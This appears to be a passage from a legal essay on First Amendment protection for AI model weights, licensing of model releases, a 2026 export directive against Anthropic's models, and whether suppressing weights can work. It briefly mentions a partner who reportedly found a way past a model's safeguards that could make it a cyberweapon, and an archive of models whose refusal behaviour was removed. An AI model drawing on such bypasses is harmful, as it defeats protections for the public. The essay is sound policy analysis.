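Weights differ from the material in all these cases. Bernstein wrote Snuffle himself, and anyone with the right software can open a gun design and look at the part. Weights are numbers set by an automatic training process, and even the engineers who ran it can't read them.

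Opponents of protection rely mainly on the fact that people can't understand weights by reading them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, prints the source code for a toy model beside a sample of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analyzing it with a computer. He concludes that weights are instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree that weights are mainly functional and call their distribution conduct. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that no human writes weights. They also argue that weights fail a test the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct, which asks whether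 someone intends a particular message and whether viewers would probably understand it.

Unreadability alone can't disqualify model weights from being protected speech. Paradis points out that nobody can read the marks on a CD or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either. Rozenshtein thinks courts have wisely avoided protecting object code, but the Third Circuit reads *Corley* as presuming that even object code is speech when it passes between programmers. The Supreme Court also doesn't always require speech to have a particular message. It protects instrumental music and abstract painting, and in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) it protected a parade whose organizers had no single message.

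A better distinction is that a CD player returns music somebody recorded, while a model produces different text for every prompt. Nobody at the company has thought of most of that text beforehand, and the developer can hardly say that the weights are a message in code when it doesn't know what the message will be. An ordinary release of weights therefore looks more like handing over a machine than mailing an encoded letter.

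### The text that weights can produce

Supporters of protection reply that a language model is an unusual machine because it is made out of speech and produces more of it. Paradis gives the fullest version of this argument. He separates a model's weights, which are data, from the algorithms that use them. The weights represent a huge collection of writing selected by people at the company. The Supreme Court protects editors who select and arrange other people's words, so he thinks it should protect developers who do the same with training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC, which he takes as evidence that the weights carry a point of view. He limits the argument to language models, excluding systems that play Go or predict how proteins fold.

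Paradis would give the weights the strongest protection and the algorithms less, because he sees most algorithms as instructions for doing something. Mark and Scher would do almost the opposite, protecting the algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not the weights. Each position follows from the feature it emphasizes, and current law doesn't clearly favor either.

The comparison with editing has a weakness, because a newspaper or social media feed shows its audience the items the editor selected, while someone who downloads weights receives none of the training documents, except for passages the model has memorized. Selecting those documents involves judgment, but that doesn't make the weights a compilation of them.

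The argument is stronger for some parts of a model's behavior than for others. Developers decide how a model should discuss abortion or the Communist Party, much as an editor would. They may also want a model to be good at finding flaws in software, but that ability doesn't express an opinion. An order aimed at how a model discusses politics would therefore interfere with editorial judgment much more directly than one aimed at its hacking ability. This distinction is hard to apply because a developer releases a single file containing both.

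### Weights as an object of research

Scientists download weights to study them. They look for the parts of a network that represent a concept, test why a model produces deceptive output, or check whether another group's published result holds up. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a 2024 comment to the Commerce Department warning that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue and might raise First Amendment problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, says his case established that code is speech. If that broad reading is right, extending protection to weights would take little further argument.

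Salib and colleagues think this research supports their side, since leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin explaining a medium-sized model. But the experts did learn something. Raw genetic sequences are also unreadable without a computer, and a law against publishing them would surely raise a First Amendment question. Rozenshtein accepts that weights resemble scientific data in some ways, but he argues that people mainly use them to run a model, not to describe the world.

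That answer works for a typical release by a large developer, but not for every release. Suppose a university group trains a small model to test a theory about deception and posts the weights with its paper so that others can repeat the measurements. Few people would want to use the model as a chatbot. Under the Third Circuit's test, the group could show who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what its readers learn. The panel in *Bernstein* also relied on evidence of how people actually used source code. The group would have a reasonable claim, but a company releasing a general-purpose assistant to millions of users would probably fail the same test. Rozenshtein allows another exception for someone who posts weights mainly to protest regulation.

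An open-weight release normally includes source code, documentation and instructions along with the weights, so an order that stopped the entire release would restrict material that is plainly speech. A developer that expects a lawsuit needs to be ready to explain what each file does and identify the people who read it, which Defense Distributed failed to do. A judge who found only the weights unprotected could then allow the rest to be published.

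### Outputs and the people who want to read them

Even if weights are not speech, the text a model generates may be. Courts could base First Amendment protection for that text on the rights of the user, the company or the reader.

The user's claim is the least controversial. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to write, much as it protects a painter's use of a brush, even though the user has less control over the model than the painter has over the brush. They doubt that a model has speech rights of its own. The Supreme Court extended such rights to corporations because corporations are associations of people, which a model is not.

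Salib and colleagues reject the claim that a model's answers are its company's speech. A chatbot can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which its engineers know nothing about, or name a favorite Beatle who is nobody's favorite at the company. Barthold (2026) disagrees in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, arguing that a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets goals for the model and decides what it will refuse to discuss. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the product.

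Barthold's main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. A majority explained that compiling a feed from other people's posts is expressive, even though software does most of the compiling. The Court returned both cases for further analysis, so this explanation was guidance for the lower courts and not strictly necessary to the result. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the decision, wondered in a separate opinion whether the answer would change if a company left moderation to an AI and no human chose what to express.

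Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, took up Barrett's question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued a chatbot company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. Conway refused to dismiss it, writing that the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM," or large language model, are speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't ready to decide that the chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled. Conway's early ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that AI companies can't take First Amendment protection for granted.

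Barthold calls the human-choice requirement unworkable because Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land. But Pollock meant to make the painting, while a company may not know that a particular conversation is taking place. Barthold's argument about readers' rights is better. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it didn't need to decide whether a foreign government had any. A reader could likewise have a right to receive a model's answers even if neither the model nor the company has a right to give them.

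The reader's right doesn't by itself establish a right to publish weights. Rozenshtein compares a model with a video game. The government could not ban the game merely because its program file isn't speech, since the ban would stop people from playing it. But most people use AI models on a company's servers and don't need the weights. A rule that kept the weights secure but left the chatbot running would barely affect them. It would more seriously affect a lawyer who can't send confidential files to an outside company, or a researcher whose questions the hosted model refuses to answer. An order like the one that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would affect readers most, because they could no longer use the models at all.

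### Which test a court would apply

The table shows how the answer might affect a ban on releasing the weights of one dangerous model.

| What the court decides | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are not speech, and the ban doesn't target speech | Rational basis, the easiest test | A sensible reason for the ban |
| The weights are at least partly speech, but the ban is aimed at what the model can do | Intermediate scrutiny | A real danger, and a ban that restricts little more speech than it needs to |
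| The weights are speech, and the ban is aimed at what the model says | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving it |

Even if a court found that weights aren't speech, the government couldn't favor models that agree with its views. Salib and colleagues, who generally defend AI safety laws, accept that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

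SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required developers of the largest models either to rule out certain extremely dangerous abilities or to take precautions against their misuse. Salib and colleagues think it should have passed intermediate scrutiny because it concerned what models enable people to do. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to any law aimed at the size, design or distribution of language models, and compares such laws to rules about the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. The comparison does not help him much, because in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control over the volume of concerts in Central Park, even though it recognized music as speech. Courts could treat a rule triggered by the amount of computing power used in training the same way.

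A rule triggered by a dangerous ability is harder to classify. If the model can break into a computer network on its own, the government can plausibly say it is regulating an act, but if the danger is that the model explains how to make a virus, the harm comes from what a person learns by reading. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny to a law that generally regulated conduct, because the plaintiffs would have broken it by communicating a message. A developer could make the same argument about a rule that depends on what a model tells people. The government would therefore probably find restrictions based on hacking easier to defend than restrictions based on biological advice, even if the biological danger is worse.

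A court might avoid deciding whether weights are protected speech by assuming that they are and then asking whether the restriction is justified. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a challenge to a law that would effectively shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted TikTok's speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's main justification, preventing China from collecting Americans' personal data, was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. It upheld the law without dissent.

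Two features of the decision would help the government in a case about weights. The Court deferred to Congress's predictions about what China might do with the data, rather than requiring proof that China had already misused it. The Court also did not require the government to choose the least restrictive option, although TikTok had proposed several milder ones. A court could use similar reasoning, without deciding whether weights are speech, to uphold a law that protects the weights of powerful models from foreign theft or delays the release of a model that can attack power grids.

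The Court did not rely on the Government's second justification, that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw, and found that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test but thought the law would survive even strict scrutiny. The government would have trouble using *TikTok* to defend an AI law whose sponsors talked mainly about dangerous ideas or misinformation, because the judge could no longer say that the content didn't matter to Congress.

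The Court also said its decision was narrow. The law addressed foreign control of TikTok, which ByteDance could end by selling the company. Americans could then have gone on posting the same videos. An American developer has no foreign owner to remove, and a ban on releasing its weights might leave it no other way to give the public a model that anyone can run and alter. The law in *TikTok* also came from Congress, which had considered the danger for years and received classified briefings. An agency that stopped a release by letter could not expect a judge to defer as much to its predictions.

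## Requiring government approval before a release

A licensing rule makes it illegal to publish something until an official approves it. The rule is a prior restraint even if officials approve almost everything, because publishing without permission is illegal whatever the publication contains. Courts still uphold some licensing rules, as long as the rules set a deadline for officials to decide, limit their reasons for refusing and let a judge overrule them quickly.

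In 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing the most advanced AI models before their release. It calls the review voluntary, but for 18 days in June it also imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. Critics argue that this made the review compulsory for everyone.

### Why needing permission restrains speech

English printers needed a license for every book until the last licensing law lapsed in 1695. The Supreme Court recalled that history in *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938). Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, was convicted of handing out religious pamphlets without the city manager's written permission, which the Georgia town required for distributing literature of any kind. She had never asked for it. The Court overturned her conviction because the ordinance subjected the press to "license and censorship."

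People who ignore a licensing law, unlike those who violate an injunction, can argue in their defense that the law is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), which concerned a civil rights march held without a permit. This is a dangerous way for an AI company to challenge a licensing law, because a court might uphold the law. Willfully violating the export rules, for example, can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

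### The Freedman safeguards

Ronald Freedman wanted to challenge Maryland's film censorship law, so he showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the state's censors. The state conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but a court convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

Justice Brennan held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court to stop it, within a short period fixed in advance. If the case goes to court, a judge must promptly make a final decision, and the censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.

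Maryland's law had none of these safeguards. The theater owner had to start the lawsuit, and the law set no deadline for the censors or the courts. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first ruling came after four months and the film won on appeal after six. Brennan thought few theater owners would fight that long over one film. He also thought that a censor, whose job is to censor, would protect free speech less reliably than a court would.

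The Court later indicated how short the period must be. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it required customs officers who seized allegedly obscene pictures to go to court within 14 days, and required a decision within another 60.

*Freedman* covers only procedure. A licensing agency that meets every deadline still can't refuse permission for a reason the First Amendment forbids, so blocking publication of a paper on code-breaking would also have to pass one of the demanding tests for restricting speech.

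Film censors could watch a whole film in two hours, but AI reviewers cannot read every answer a model might give. They have to test a sample, and they can always think of another test. This makes a fair deadline harder to set but also more important, since the review could otherwise continue indefinitely.

### Permits that do not depend on content

The rules are looser when a permit does not depend on what the speaker wants to say. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned a permit requirement for events of more than 50 people in Chicago's parks. Advocates of legalizing marijuana had received permits for some rallies but not others, and argued that the Park District had to go to court whenever it refused one. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that *Freedman* did not apply because the district was coordinating the use of limited space rather than censoring speech.

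Even a content-neutral permit system for speech in a park needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. The Chicago ordinance listed the grounds for refusing a permit and required officials to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal. Rejected applicants could appeal within the agency and then sue.

Without clear standards, officials can hide the real reason for refusing approval. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor decide, almost without limits, which newspapers could put vending racks on the sidewalk. The newspaper did not have to show that the mayor had abused this power. The Court feared that publishers would soften their criticism of him to avoid a refusal.

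A law requiring approval of a model's security precautions could well fall under *Thomas*. *Freedman* would fit better if reviewers decided whether a model could tell people about viruses or ciphers. A developer could also argue that *Thomas* should not apply at all, because park permits are needed to keep two groups from using the same lawn at once, and one company's release does not prevent another's. Neither case applies if the material is not speech.

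### Encryption licenses

In *Bernstein*, a 1999 decision on encryption exports that has since been withdrawn, a Ninth Circuit panel applied *Freedman* to a national security licensing system. The export rules gave officials 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the agency, but it only had to decide within a "reasonable time," and they could not ask a court to review the final decision. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. The panel thought this standard gave them almost unlimited discretion, and found that the rules had none of *Freedman*'s safeguards.

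The government argued that it wanted to control what encryption software did, not the ideas in it. The panel rejected this argument because the rules still required cryptographers to get permission before communicating with one another in source code. A judge today could disagree with the panel, especially one who adopted the Third Circuit's 2026 reasoning on files for 3D-printing guns.

When the government relaxed the rules in 2000, it let people post most publicly available encryption source code without waiting for approval, as long as they notified officials. Under a notice requirement, officials learn what someone is publishing but cannot delay it. For an open-weight release, notice would often come too late to help the government.

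### Gag orders on companies

Courts have accepted secrecy rules more readily when a company learned the secret from the government. For example, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's prior approval, and can forbid the company to reveal that it received the letter.

In *In re National Security Letter* (2017), the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare challenged these gag orders. The Ninth Circuit treated the orders as content-based restrictions on speech, but held that the law behind them satisfied strict scrutiny. It doubted that *Freedman* applied, since the law did not make companies submit their speech to a censor, but left the question open because the law had the safeguards *Freedman* would require. If a company objects to a gag, the government must go to court within 30 days and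 justify the secrecy, and the judge should rule quickly. The FBI must also reconsider many gags after three years and when it closes the investigation.

Congress added most of these protections in 2015, after the government had lost earlier court cases. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the government, not the company, must start the court case.

*Twitter v. Garland* (2023) was more favorable to the government. In 2014 Twitter wanted to publish exactly how many surveillance demands it had received, but the government allowed only broad ranges, and the FBI said the exact figures were classified. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the government, relying partly on secret evidence that Twitter's lawyers had not seen. It found the available procedures sufficient and distinguished the restriction from ordinary censorship because Twitter knew the figures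 only through its part in the government's confidential investigations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

This reasoning would help the government keep an AI company quiet about a classified test or an intelligence warning. It would help much less with a model the company built or a cipher attack its researchers discovered.

The gag cases still show that the government can protect national security while meeting deadlines and facing court review. Congress gave the FBI, which investigates spies and terrorists, 30 days to go to court after a recipient objects to a gag order. An AI licensing agency might need more time for technical tests, but it could hardly argue that secrecy made court review impossible.

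### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order on AI security on June 2, 2026. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30.

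The order, as printed in the Federal Register, makes the NSA director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models," based on classified tests of the models' hacking ability. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

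The order imposes no prior restraint on its face. A developer can decline to take part, and one that participates still does not need permission to release its model. *Freedman* does not bar a company from voluntarily showing officials its work, any more than it bars a newspaper from asking the Pentagon to check a story.

If the review became compulsory, the 30-day period would be a weak safeguard. It covers the government's access before the model goes to trusted partners, but the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before its public release. The order also doesn't require officials to give reasons for an objection or to go to court, and under section 5(c) it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

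The disclaimer of mandatory licensing is also narrow. It applies only to the section on frontier models, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The administration could therefore use export law against a developer without contradicting the order's text, and it did so 10 days later.

### The June 12 directive

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed in a later lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works to prevent authoritarian government. Both models were already on the market, but the order still restrained future communication, as the order against the newspaper did in *Near*.

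The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation. Egan says the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China and does not make them public.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter extended well beyond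 those countries to cover every foreign person in the world.

It is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. The user receives text, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software remotely, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

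Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond that access to a model is as good as a transfer of technology. A competitor can ask the model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a similar one, a process called distillation. But the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a program's object code inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

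The export regulations exempt software that the publisher has made widely available, and the separate law on economic sanctions exempts "informational materials." Both exemptions reflect First Amendment values, according to the Harvard Law Review. They could let a judge rule against a directive like this one without deciding whether a model or its answers are speech.

If a court did reach the First Amendment, the government could argue that it had restricted only foreigners, and that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. A challenger could reply that Americans lost access too and have their own right to receive information. This reply would be particularly strong if officials knew that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in 90 minutes.

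The two sides also disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the company's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make it work as a cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

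Anthropic complied with the directive, but replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

Under *Freedman*, the government would have had to bring its evidence to a judge quickly. The judge could have examined the technique, compared Fable with other models and perhaps ordered something milder, such as blocking certain requests while Anthropic fixed the problem. Instead, the officials who had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model also decided what would happen when the company refused.

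### How the restrictions ended

A customer challenged the directive before Anthropic did. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. Legion claimed that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest," as quoted in War on the Rocks. The company also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

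The government began to relax the restrictions three days later. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. The letter said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not explain the phrase, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

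Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department kept the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

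These terms matter to the speech question because they apply to models that did not yet exist. A company that makes such a promise to get a restriction lifted may feel it needs approval for its next release, although no law requires that approval. The government lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, which also removed the main reason for an injunction.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the government had requested the limited release and that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had received a request rather than an order.

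### The secret framework and the lawsuit over it

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August the White House would not say what its completed framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official conceded to reporters that the framework was not classified.

Large technology companies learned more about the framework than the public did. The White House went through it with staff from leading companies on August 4, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Three people familiar with the policy told the reporters that it would not apply to open-weight models. That exemption reduces the conflict with the First Amendment, because the policy would not restrict the releases that researchers study. The exemption is odd for a security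 measure, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. The reason may be that open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

Open-source developers could still be at a disadvantage. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the White House largely left them out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. A small company deciding whether to keep its weights private can't easily find out what review it would face.

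Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It also asked which companies were participating, on what terms, and what law authorized the review. On September 1 it sued four agencies to speed up their response. The lawsuit concerns access to government records, so winning it would not stop the reviews or establish that they violate the First Amendment.

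Disclosing the program's rules could make a First Amendment challenge possible. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that courts cannot review government action they cannot identify, and that companies left out of the program cannot know why. The city in *Lakewood* had a published ordinance, but a developer that suspects officials of punishing it for its opinions would first need to learn the normal rules before it could show that officials had departed from them.

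The agencies agreed in September to a process for releasing records, but on October 30 they refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying list of 30 documents, totaling 60 pages. One document is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31. The agencies withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations or legal advice.

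Two of these exemptions seem doubtful as grounds for withholding the framework. The claim that it contains classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. The agencies might be protecting a classified passage, such as the threshold for coverage, but they also said they could not separate out any part for release. The exemption for internal deliberations ordinarily does not cover a policy that an agency has adopted and put into effect, and it is even harder to apply to one that officials have discussed with outside companies.

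### How the 2026 arrangements compare

The table compares the 2026 arrangements with encryption licensing and the national security letter law. A truly voluntary arrangement does not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, so the entries for the executive order and the framework matter only if participation is compulsory in practice.

| Arrangement | Permission legally required? | Short, fixed deadline? | Prompt court review? | Burden on the government? | Clear public standards? |
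|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption licenses in *Bernstein* | Yes | No; 90 days, then possibly the president | No | No | No |
| National security letter gags | The company must stay silent unless the gag ends | Yes; 30 days to go to court after an objection | Yes | Yes | Mostly; the statute lists the harms |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Partly; 30 days of access, but no limit before public release | No | No | No; the tests are classified |
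| June 12 directive | Yes, for transfers to foreigners | No | No | No | No; a broad risk test, without details |
| August framework | Officially no | Not public | None known | Not public | No |

The June directive is the hardest to defend because it was compulsory and had none of the safeguards. It would also be hard to defend under the looser rule in *Thomas*, which still requires clear standards and effective court review. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the main statute people use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it has to bring the lawsuit itself, and no special deadline applies.

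The Commerce Department could have kept the license requirement in place for as long as it wanted, whereas customs officers who seized imported pictures had to go to court or give them back. The administration could point out that it acted quickly in practice. Anthropic waited 18 days and OpenAI 12, far less than the 74 days the Supreme Court allowed for the pictures.

### Whether the review is really voluntary

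The administration's case starts with the order's text, which makes the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service also treats the framework as voluntary, warning that major developers might decline to participate and leave gaps in the government's coverage. Developers also have reasons to join, since they can learn how their models perform on classified tests and get help finding weaknesses before criminals do.

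On this view, the June directive was a separate measure under a separate law. Officials believed a specific model had a serious flaw, asked the developer to act, and used export controls when it refused. They lifted the controls once they were satisfied. The executive order did not promise that the government would ignore a dangerous model just because its developer declined to take part in a review.

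Critics think licensing can't be separated from the power to restrict models after release. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the disclaimer of licensing means nothing if the government can severely restrict a model released without clearance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that developers now need permission to release a frontier model. It cites a report that officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

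*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, another article by Conner for the Center for American Progress, makes the argument most fully. He argues that export controls on one company, a limited launch by its main competitor two weeks later, and then a secret framework for everyone together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He also worries that officials could show favoritism, for example by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model but not its Democratic counterpart, or by secretly demanding changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. These examples are hypothetical, but the rule in *Lakewood* is meant to prevent this kind of abuse.

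The Electronic Frontier Foundation compares the directive to the encryption controls it fought in the 1990s and considers export controls especially suspect when they lack clear and fair standards. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, is more concerned that companies may share less with the government if others that are open about their models' weaknesses end up having to withdraw those models.

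The critics are right that the June directive was a license requirement, in law as well as in effect. Their case against the framework is less certain. Their best evidence is that Anthropic refused a request and faced a compulsory order soon afterward, and that OpenAI accepted a similar request two weeks later. VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models also supports them. But a developer may cooperate because it sees a real danger or wants good relations with a large customer. To win in court, a developer would have to show that officials threatened it, under the rules on coercion in *Vullo*.

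A recent ruling may make such a case easier to bring. In August 2026 a federal district judge ruled that the government's attempts to ban Anthropic's products and label the company a supply-chain risk were "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The ruling did not concern the export directive, but a developer could cite it as evidence that its fear of retaliation was reasonable.

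Many critics do not object to government approval itself. On the day of the June directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Conner would have Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Rozenshtein, who thinks the legal basis for the directive was at least plausible, also wants Congress to set standards and define a process.

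Such a law could follow *Freedman* fairly closely. It might give the government 30 days to test a model, then require officials to let the developer release it or ask a judge to extend the delay. Judges would need technical advisers and a secure way to examine classified evidence. The hardest case would be a model whose safety is still uncertain when time runs out. Under *Freedman*, the government bears the burden of proof, so the developer could release the model.

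## Checking whether suppression would work and what it would cost

A lawful order can still fail to keep a secret, and after *Nebraska Press* a judge will want to know beforehand whether the order would work. A government lawyer therefore needs to find out who else has the material and how soon somebody could reproduce it before going to court.

### Copies that people already have

Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered its weights only to approved researchers. On March 3 someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model spread quickly through torrents, which let people download a file from one another without relying on a central server. About two and a half weeks later, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied it to a project and its copies, 403 repositories in all, but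 the notice did not affect the torrents. In July Meta let the public download LLaMA's successor.

Some people now make copies in case a model disappears. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, describes a members' archive that shares open models by torrent and gives extra credit to anyone who keeps the only copy of one. On November 30 the archive listed 33 items totaling about 936 gigabytes. Someone had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests from 23 of them. The originals were all still online the next day, so nobody had yet needed the archive. It is also small, since a single model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, though that much data fits on a portable drive.

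Film studios had the same trouble with DeCSS, the DVD-decryption program in *Corley*. It appeared online in October 1999, and by the trial the next summer hundreds of websites claimed to offer it. The defendants argued that an injunction would come too late. Judge Lewis Kaplan admitted that this troubled him but issued the injunction anyway, reasoning that otherwise people could escape the law by pointing out that others were breaking it too.

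A California appeals court was more receptive to this argument in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). An industry group claimed that DeCSS revealed its trade secrets and got a preliminary injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had posted the program. The appeals court reversed because the group had not shown that the information was still secret when he posted it. The two plaintiffs had relied on different laws, since Congress had banned distributing tools like DeCSS whether or not they were secret, while trade-secret law protects only secrets. A government trying to keep model weights from foreign armies would be closer to the industry group's position, because its order would achieve nothing once those armies had the file.

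### People outside the order

An injunction binds only the parties and people who knowingly act with them. A web host that knowingly posted a forbidden model on the developer's behalf would be in contempt, but a stranger who posted a copy they already had would not be, unless the government sued that person too.

In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), Judge Learned Hand refused to punish a man for infringing a patent in his own business, although an injunction had barred the man's former employer from infringing it. Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large," since people are entitled to a hearing before a judge restricts them. An engineer who left an AI company that was under an injunction and later worked out the company's method independently would have a similar defense. Her defense would be much weaker if she had taken the company's files with her.

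Orders are even harder to enforce against foreigners. An American court generally has no power over someone abroad who has no connection to the United States, and a foreign court might not enforce its order. In 1997 the makers of the encryption program PGP got around export controls by printing its source code in books, which they could legally send abroad. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Printing the weights of a large model would be impractical, since a trillion numbers at 5,000 to a page would fill 200 million pages, but people could send a short paper on breaking a cipher abroad as easily as they sent the books.

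Britain failed to suppress *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, because the book was published in the United States. The government had won temporary orders against British newspapers in 1986, but an American publisher released the book in July 1987, and travelers brought copies home. In 1988 Britain's highest court refused to permanently ban reporting on its contents because worldwide publication had already destroyed the secrecy.

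An order can also publicize the material it is meant to suppress. In February 2008, Jeffrey White, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered an internet company to disable the main web address of WikiLeaks, which had posted a Swiss bank's documents. Copies stayed up at addresses in other countries. White lifted the order two weeks later, finding that it had produced the opposite of its intended effect and that the press coverage had drawn attention to the documents.

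Something similar had happened the year before with a 32-character key for decrypting high-definition movie discs. The organization that managed the key demanded that websites remove it, and the news site Digg complied on May 1, 2007, but its users rebelled. A Google search for the key returned about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

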